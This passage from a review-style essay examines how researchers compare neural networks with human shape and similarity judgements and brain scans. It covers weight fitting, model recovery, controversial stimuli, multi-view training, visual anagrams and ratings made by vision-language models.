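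The last step, from a thin matrix to a full one, seems not worth taking, since it adds about a million weights without improving accuracy. The case for giving up fitting altogether is weaker. The simulations without fitting generated artificial answers from a network's original distances, and one of the candidates had exactly those distances, so it could lose only by chance. Recovery is therefore easy if people's representations are identical to some network's, but an average score of 43 per cent on human choices, against a ceiling of 67.8, suggests that they aren't.

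All such simulations are limited because the network that generated the choices was always among the candidates. In a real study the choices come from people, so none of the candidates is the true source. Avitan and Golan therefore call successful recovery necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison. The recovery percentages also depend on which networks are compared, and would presumably be higher for a few very different ones.

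The simulations also did not use shape judgements, which might separate networks better or worse than judgements of general similarity do. Experiments on shape have mostly collected thousands of choices rather than millions, and recovery was poorest when there were only thousands. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between fitted networks in those experiments, but less of a reason to distrust German and Jacobs's result for Fribbles, where a code for parts scored around 15 points higher than pixels and VGG-16 after fitting.

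### Nine networks and one brain region

Avitan and Golan's result suggests another reading of an influential brain-scanning study. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine networks, from 8 to 201 layers deep, with scans of the inferior temporal cortex of 24 people who had viewed 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places.

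Their fitting was fairly restrained. They reduced each layer to 100 components, gave each component a single weight that couldn't be negative, and then weighted the layers in the same way. They tested the result on people and pictures left out of the fitting. With the components reweighted, trained networks accounted for 48 per cent of the explainable variance, up from 21 per cent.

Reweighting the components also made the networks more alike. Beforehand, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the normal variation in how well one person's scans predict another's, and afterwards none did. Storrs and colleagues concluded that what the networks have in common, such as many layers of local filters, matters more than their differences.

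That may be right, but a test that can't distinguish the networks would produce the same result. The data were also noisy, and each test used only 12 pictures, which make 66 pairs. Model recovery could help decide between the two interpretations, but it would need realistic simulated brain scans. Avitan and Golan warn against inferring the size of the trade-off for brain data from its size for odd-one-out choices.

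### The defence of fitting

Storrs and colleagues give two reasons for fitting. The networks had not learned the categories "person" or "face", so nobody should expect the networks' features to occur in the same proportions as in people. Brain scanners also pick up some features more strongly than others, so even a perfect model could fail an unfitted test. But they recommend leaving the network unfitted when a researcher wants to know which kinds of training produce human proportions.

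Differences between people are another reason to allow fitting. If one person's brain can't predict another's without some transformation, it would be odd to deny a network one. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the strictest kind of transformation that still maps one individual's brain onto another's as accurately as possible. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a network passes if it differs from individual brains no more than they differ from one another.

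Thobani and colleagues argue that accuracy and identification need not conflict. In human brain scans, a method that paired up individual units was worse than linear regression both at predicting one person's responses from another's and at telling brain areas apart. Very strict methods can fail to match even two examples of the same thing. In simulations, a very flexible method also lost some ability to tell a network's layers apart, so a method of intermediate flexibility worked best.

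This doesn't contradict Avitan and Golan, because telling brain areas apart is a different task from identifying which of 20 networks produced a set of noisy choices. But the rule could apply to choices too. Higashi's model of how people arranged faces, for example, needed only different weights for each person on shared dimensions. If shape judgements vary between people in the same way, a full matrix gives a network far more freedom than is needed to match one person's judgements to another's.

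Some uses of fitting don't depend on identifying a mechanism at all. A brain–computer interface, for example, needs only accurate predictions.

### Stimuli on which the networks disagree

Avitan and Golan suggest several ways to keep the benefits of fitting. Researchers could restrict the transformation, for example by forbidding negative features, as VICE does, or build networks that need less fitting. A simulated zebrafish brain, whose true connections are known, illustrates the value of restrictions. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), an unrestricted model largely failed to recover how one group of cells drives another, while a model given the possible connections recovered their signs and relative strengths.

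Researchers can also examine which parts of the data a network predicts, as well as its total score. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found that trained and untrained networks sometimes predict brain responses about equally well but capture different dimensions of them.

The most promising remedy is to test the networks on different pictures. If two networks give the same answer on 95 per cent of random trials, only 50 trials in 1,000 can favour one over the other. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed generating images on which networks disagree. At least one network must then be wrong about each image, whatever people answer, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer in advance.

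Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, extended this from naming to similarity. They compared six copies of VGG-16, each trained on a different combination of task and pictures, using faces from a generator with adjustable settings for shape and surface. A computer changed these settings to maximise

$$U = \sum_m p(m)\, f(\text{own score}_m - \text{best rival's score}_m), \qquad f(x) = -e^{-10x}$$

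The formula treats each network *m* in turn as the true model of people, with prior probability *p*(*m*). It compares how well a second copy of *m*, trained from a different random start, and the best rival network each predict *m*'s dissimilarities. A lead of 0.2 for the copy contributes −0.14, a tie −1, and a deficit of 0.1 contributes −2.7. The search therefore concentrates on networks whose data a rival would predict better than their own copy would, which is the failure that model recovery detects.

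Thirty people arranged pairs of these faces from "identical" to "maximally different". Two other groups of 30 did the same, one with random faces and the other with faces chosen to cover an even range of differences. No network was clearly best on either of these two ordinary sets. On the evenly spaced set, all six came close to the noise ceiling, which would normally look like success. On the controversial set, one network did significantly better than the other five, and it was also the best on a second controversial set. That network had learned to work out from a picture the generator's settings for a face's three-dimensional shape and surface.

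The winning network had an advantage because the test faces came from the generator whose settings it had learned. Two of the losing networks had also trained on faces from this generator, so familiarity with such faces alone doesn't explain the result. Golan and colleagues plan to repeat the test with other generators.

Scores on images made so that classifiers disagree need careful reading. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 images that pairs of classifiers put in different categories. All four classifiers had been trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels. Sixty people chose between the two categories. On the images made with it, each classifier matched a participant's answer 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority answer among the other participants matched that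 person's answer at least 85 per cent of the time.

The average of about 50 per cent follows from the design, since each answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. The finding is that none of the four did better than the rest. Results from 17 other classifiers that played no part in making the images give a fairer measure of the gap. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

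Golan and colleagues compared unfitted distances, so their experiment doesn't show that controversial stimuli would make a comparison of fitted networks informative. But their method can use weights fitted beforehand. For object shape, researchers could fit several networks to choices between ordinary outlines, fix the weights, and then search for new outlines on which the fitted networks make different predictions. Plain outlines have no surface texture, so a network that had matched people by relying on wood grain couldn't do so here.

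## Whether different training closes the gap

Most of the mismatches described so far come from networks trained to label single photographs. This training never requires a network to infer what an object looks like from behind, and it rewards the use of any texture that predicts the label. The mismatches might therefore be caused by the training rather than by something common to all neural networks. If so, networks trained in other ways should show fewer of them.

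Much of the evidence about newer networks comes from recognition tests, in which each trial has a correct answer. These tests, like O'Connell and colleagues' matching task, give only indirect evidence about similarity.

### Learning from several views of a scene

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa tested the effect of training on viewpoint in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*. Their best network, VGGT, takes several photographs of a scene from different positions and learns to predict where each camera was and how far away the surface at each pixel is. VGGT is a general-purpose transformer with no built-in geometry. Its input comes from DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on single images without labels, so DINOv2-Large is a natural baseline.

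Each trial showed two views of one object, A and A′, and one picture of a different object, B, and the task was to find B. The objects ranged from chairs and cars to abstract shapes with no name. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials in total. The researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 100.

| | Normalised accuracy (%) | Equivalent on a trial with three options (%) |
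|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0 | 89 |
| People | 78.9 | 86 |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5 | 52 |

VGGT's performance didn't differ significantly from people's, so a network can overcome the kind of trouble with viewpoint that VGG-16 had with the Fribbles. But training on several views isn't always enough, because three other multi-view networks did worse than people.

### Reading an answer from the network's confidence

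VGGT has no output for "odd one out", so the researchers used another of its outputs. Along with the depth of each pixel, the network predicts a confidence, *c*. If *e* is the error in the predicted depth, the main part of the penalty during training is

$$c\,e - \alpha \log c$$

where α is a constant. High confidence makes an error more costly, while the second term discourages low confidence. For an expected error of *e*, the penalty is smallest at *c* = α/*e*, so halving the expected error doubles the best value of *c*. The network therefore learns to predict how accurate its own depth estimates are.

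Two photographs of the same surface should allow a more reliable estimate than photographs of two unrelated surfaces. On this assumption, Bonnen and colleagues gave the network each pair of pictures as if both came from one scene, and averaged its confidence over the pixels. Suppose the averages are 9 for A with A′, 5 for A with B, and 6 for A′ with B. The pairs that include A average 7, those that include A′ average 7.5, and those that include B average only 5.5, so B is the odd one out. Nobody trained the network on this task or fitted it to human answers.

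People were also right more often when the margin between the matching pair and the other two, 3.5 in this example, was larger. The researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by margin. People were right 63 per cent of the time in the group with the smallest margins and 92.5 per cent in the group with the largest. The correlation between margin and accuracy across the groups was 0.83.

The researchers compared people's reaction times with the earliest of VGGT's 24 layers at which the answer was correct and stayed correct in every later layer. To get each layer's answer, they compared its patches by cosine similarity instead of using confidence. People took longer on trials that the network solved in later layers, with group averages between 3.2 and 4.2 seconds and a correlation of 0.80.

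Both correlations are between averages over many trials. Averaging removes noise, so the correlations for single trials must be weaker. After controlling for confidence, the correlation between solution layer and reaction time was only 0.16, and its *p*-value suggests that it was calculated from about 1,500 separate trials. The researchers also warn that the same trials may simply be hard for both the network and people. People move their eyes back and forth between the objects, while VGGT processes the pictures in a single pass.

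### Matching an object and judging similarity

The correct answer is "no match" both for a mug and a teacup and for a mug and a brick, and VGGT's training doesn't explicitly reward it for distinguishing the two pairs. The link between its margin and human errors is indirect evidence that it does, because people make more errors when A and B look alike. But people also make more errors when A and A′ are seen from very different viewpoints, and the margin doesn't separate these two sources of difficulty.

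VGGT processes two pictures together, so its activations for A depend on whether the other picture is A′ or B. This means its confidence readout isn't a distance between two fixed points. DINOv2-Large processed each picture alone, and the researchers scored it by cosine distance. The 54-point gap between the two networks therefore reflects differences in processing and readout as well as training. Researchers could fill a dissimilarity matrix with VGGT's confidences and correlate it with people's ratings of shape, but this study didn't collect those ratings.

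### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Different training also improves sensitivity to the arrangement of parts. Baker and colleagues based their claim about global shape partly on six rearranged silhouettes and one network. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built a stricter test from 72 pairs of pictures in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Both pictures in a pair are made of the same 16 square pieces, arranged differently to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

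They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the model predicted how to make the picture more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. The program moved the second prediction's pieces back to their original places and combined the two predictions, so the picture gradually came to look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

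The Configural Shape Score is the percentage of picture pairs for which a network classifies both animals correctly, choosing from nine animals. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. A network that only detected which pieces were present would score zero, because both pictures in a pair contain the same pieces and would get the same label. Ignoring texture isn't enough to raise the score, because the network must get both arrangements right.

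Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6 per cent (17 of 72 pairs). A SigLIP transformer of the same size scored 77.8 per cent (56 pairs), although the two are almost equally accurate on ImageNet (76 and 75 per cent). The highest scores all came from transformers trained on unlabelled images or on images paired with text, and the best of them approached the human score.

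Doshi and colleagues tested whether networks could solve the task by looking only at the seams where pieces meet. They used BagNets, whose units respond to regions at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, which can cover a seam but not a whole animal. BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, so the seams alone contain too little information to solve the task, at least for networks of this kind.

Networks trained on stylized images relied on shape more often when shape and texture conflicted, but they were little or no better at the anagrams. O'Connell and colleagues had found much the same for viewpoint. Evidently, a network can stop relying on texture without learning to use the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

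The comparison between SigLIP and the ImageNet transformer doesn't isolate the effect of training with text. SigLIP was also trained on far more images, and it classified each picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the categories, while the other network used a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. The difference in classification method is unlikely to explain the whole 54-point gap, but the study can't show how much of the gap comes from text and how much from the amount of data.

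### Blocking attention between patches

Attention lets patches in a vision transformer draw on one another. Doshi and colleagues restricted it in one layer at a time to test whether the anagrams require communication between distant patches. Each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps of it, or only on patches farther away. They tested DINOv2-B/14, which scored 61 per cent on the anagrams, and the ImageNet transformer.

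Restricting DINOv2 to nearby patches sharply lowered its score, especially when the restriction applied to the middle layers. Restricting it to distant patches made little or no difference. The ImageNet transformer depended less on distant patches. The researchers concluded that DINOv2's middle layers revise each patch using information from the whole image.

The two restrictions also differ in how many patches they block. DINOv2 divides the picture into a grid of 256 patches, and at most 13 of them, counting the patch itself, lie within two steps of any given patch. The first restriction therefore blocks about 95 per cent of the patches and the second about 5 per cent, so some of the damage may come from the number of blocked patches rather than their distance. Allowing each patch to draw on 13 patches chosen at random from the whole picture would separate the two explanations. Still, the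 milder effect on the ImageNet transformer suggests that the better network gets more from the patches it loses.

Doshi and colleagues also compared pictures by the cosine similarity of their representations, which bears more directly on shape similarity. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another network trained with text, the representations of a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces were more alike than those of two wolves made from different pieces. In the late layers, those of the two wolves were more alike, and sharing pieces no longer mattered. In every layer of ResNet-50, which scored 17 per cent on the anagrams, sharing pieces mattered more than showing the same animal.

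This unfitted comparison shows that some networks' distances depend on more than local features. But two wolves share a category as well as an overall shape, so EVA-CLIP's distances may reflect the category, which the network recognises from the shape. A good score on the anagrams also doesn't ensure a human-like geometry. The SigLIP network that Muttenthaler and colleagues used as a teacher predicted only 44 per cent of the THINGS choices before they fitted it.

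### Matching shapes across textures

Abstract outlines are a harder test for networks trained with text because they have no obvious names. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) tested several vision-language models, which take pictures and written questions as input and answer in words. Each picture had four panels, and the model had to pick which of three shapes was identical to the first. This is also a recognition test. The researchers extracted the shapes automatically from regions of photographs, so most don't correspond to a familiar object.

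The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the matching shape was rotated. In the second column, random textures also filled the shape and the background. Guessing would give 33%.

| | Plain colours | Random textures |
|---|---|---|
| Best vision-language model | 94 | 79 |
| CLIP, own distances | 76 | 40 |
| CLIP, after shape training | 94 | 80 |
| DINOv2, own distances | 94 | 35 |
| DINOv2, after shape training | 94 | 63 |
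| Network trained only on this task | 100 | 100 |
| People | 100 | 100 |

In shape training, Eppel and colleagues trained a small network to extract shape from the representations of an already trained CLIP or DINOv2 model. This doubled CLIP's score for textured shapes, so CLIP's representations contained a good deal of information about shape that had little influence on the distances between them. The result supports the view that networks hold the right information in the wrong proportions, but only partly, because the score rose only to 80 per cent.

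The network trained from scratch on this task was perfect in both conditions. This shows that a neural network can separate a shape from its texture when the training requires it. But the network learned exactly what the test measures, so it isn't a model of how people acquire the ability.

The vision-language models did better on familiar shapes, with the best score on textured shapes rising from 79 to 91 per cent when the shapes were traced from objects such as cars and cats. To find out how much the models relied on words, Eppel and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each panel separately and then choose using only the descriptions. Its score fell from 90 to 84 per cent with plain colours but rose from 58 to 68 per cent with textures. They take this as a sign that the model's representation contains little more about a shape than its verbal description does. The rise with textures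 could also be because describing a shape first helps the model ignore the background.

### Silhouettes and newer models

The vision-language models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones do much better on a related task. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (August 2026), Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 80 filled silhouettes with 16 possible answers. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than people. On Kubilius and colleagues' silhouettes, people had clearly outperformed the networks.

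Only four of these 34 also matched people in which silhouettes they got wrong. By the κ measure of error consistency, two people agreed at 0.49 on average. The four models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached this level or slightly exceeded it. The other 30 stayed below it, and their median was 78 per cent of the human level. Better recognition of silhouettes therefore doesn't imply that a model finds the same shapes hard as people do, but the four exceptions rule out any claim that networks can't do both. (The silhouettes have been public for years, so some models may have met them in training.)

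The study also included 500 odd-one-out trials from THINGS, which do measure similarity, but not specifically of shape. Among the models that only turn images into representations, CLIP did best, matching people's most common choice on 50 per cent of trials. Ten of the 23 commercial models did better than CLIP. Seven smaller vision-language models with public weights did no better than always picking the same position, although the kinds of image network they contain do better on their own. A vision-language model's answers can therefore fail to reflect everything its image network represents.

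Viewpoint remains difficult for some recent vision-language models. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether sixteen of them could recognise a layout from a new angle. In four of the five display conditions they were right on about 25 per cent of trials, which is chance with four options. When the display had shapes without colours, they were right on only 13 per cent. The one human observer did far better. The test concerns how objects are arranged, so it doesn't show how well the models represent a single object. But it suggests that VGGT's success with several views hasn't carried over to models trained mainly on pictures and text.

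### Similarity of drawings and abstract shapes

Tests of similarity judgements give less consistent results. Mukherjee and Rogers (2024), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, used two-probe choices with 128 sketches of birds, dogs, chairs and cars, and with 64 abstract outlines. The instructions let people decide what "similar" meant. The researchers turned the choices for each set into a two-dimensional map, then used regression to predict each drawing's position from three main dimensions of a network's dissimilarity matrix.

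Two of the five networks were vision transformers with the same design, one trained on category labels and the other, CLIP, trained to match images to text. The table gives the percentage of variance in the human map that each network explained after fitting.

| Network | Sketches | Abstract shapes |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56 | 72 |
| VGG-19 | 63 | 76 |
| ResNet-18 | 73 | 68 |
| Transformer trained on labels | 43 | 64 |
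| Transformer trained with text (CLIP) | 84 | 79 |

CLIP did best on both sets and the other transformer did worst, so the difference must come from training rather than architecture. Like SigLIP, CLIP was trained on far more images, and Mukherjee and Rogers say that only a comparison on matched data could separate the effect of the training method from that of the amount of data.

The result for sketches has little to do with shape. A model that recorded only whether a sketch showed a bird, dog, chair or car explained 91 per cent of the variance, more than any network. The abstract shapes are better evidence because people can't sort them by what they depict. But they came from four base shapes, and people's map grouped them into the same four families, so a network could explain much of the variance just by separating the families. The fitting also inflates the scores a little, because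 the regression used seven predictors for only 64 shapes. Seven columns of random numbers would explain about 11 per cent of the variance.

CLIP lost its lead on the abstract shapes when Mukherjee and Rogers skipped the fitting and predicted people's choices directly from each network's cosine distances. It was then the worst network for abstract shapes, though the best for sketches. Training with text may have given CLIP features that matter for shape, but its distances also depend on many things that people ignore in these drawings. The fitted scores alone would suggest that this training brings a network closer to human shape similarity, but the unfitted scores for abstract shapes suggest the opposite.

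### The shape of faces

A network can also learn to use shape from a narrower task. In *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments* (Strehle and Tong, 2025), people saw a target face and chose which of two others was more like it. One differed from the target in shape and the other in surface texture. The faces came from a generator that controls shape and texture separately, so the choices show which difference mattered more.

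When all three faces looked straight ahead, people favoured shape on 70.1 per cent of trials, and a network trained to recognise faces did so on 60.4 per cent. When the two alternatives were turned by 22.5 degrees, the figures were 60.1 and 58.3 per cent. The network's distances were used without fitting. Its preference for shape also correlated with people's, at 0.51 for frontal faces and 0.46 for turned ones.

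This is direct evidence about similarity judgements, and the design avoids confusing shape with category. But the percentages depend on how large the changes in shape and texture were, so they aren't general measures of how much people or networks rely on shape. The conference abstract also reports no results for an untrained network or one trained on other objects, so it doesn't establish whether learning to recognise faces produced the preference.

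### Asking a model how similar two things are

A vision-language model can rate similarity in words, so researchers don't need to choose a layer or a distance. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked several models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs from 1 to 9. They compared these ratings with people's ratings and with distances from CLIP networks and networks trained on labels.

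The rocks belong to 30 geological types with 12 photographs each. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's when averaged by type, and vision-language models generally did better than the other networks. The correlations were modest for single pairs. Each comparison between two types averages 144 pairs, which can hide disagreement about individual rocks. But most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so noise in the human data may explain much of why the correlations were weaker for single pairs.

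Sanders and colleagues then made an eight-dimensional map from each set of ratings or distances and aligned it with the human map. GPT-4o's map correlated strongly with the human map on lightness (0.93) and shininess (0.91). Only the eighth dimension may involve shape, and there the correlation was 0.68 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for a large CLIP network and 0.41 for ResNet-50. The link to shape is inferred from how the rocks look, because nobody had collected ratings for that dimension.

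They also tested whether the maps could predict how people classify rocks after training. They used Nosofsky's exemplar model, in which similarity falls with distance as *s* = *e*^(−*cd*). In its simplest form, the probability of putting rock *i* in category *J* is

$$P(J\mid i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in J}s_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{all }k}s_{ik}}$$

where the sums run over the examples people learned from. The version that Sanders and colleagues fitted has two more parameters, for guessing and for how decisively people respond.

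| Source of the map | Variance explained (%) | With five extra dimensions and fitted weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings | 89.5 | 92.8 |
| People's ratings | 83.5 | 92.1 |
| CLIP's distances | 72.9 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-50's distances | 55.0 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o's map predicted people's classifications better than the map from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings are a less noisy version of human similarity, which is plausible given how few ratings each pair received. Fitting weights and adding dimensions removed most of the differences between maps. GPT-4o may also have outperformed CLIP partly because it was shown both rocks at once, while CLIP represented each separately.

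Shape plays a larger part in *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). People and five vision-language models saw an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. The alterations grew over up to 20 steps and included removing or adding parts, deforming the shape and changing the texture. These ratings are graded judgements about naming, which are close to similarity judgements but not the same.

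People and models both lowered their ratings most for changes to parts and shape. Rank correlations between a model's ratings and people's ran from about 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the model and the type of change. But by the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. Rank correlation doesn't detect this difference because it compares only the order of the ratings. One model, Qwen2-VL, often accepted the same name even for two completely different objects, so some of its high ratings may reflect a tendency to agree.

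The wording of a question can change a model's internal geometry as well as its answer. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used RSA to compare representations of the same images after questions about shape and after questions about colour. The similarities depended more on shape after a question about shape and more on colour after a question about colour, although shape remained the main influence after both. People's judgements also depend on the instructions, as Magri and Konkle found. A vision-language model therefore has no single dissimilarity matrix to compare with people's, and a fair test of shape has to ask the model and people the same question.
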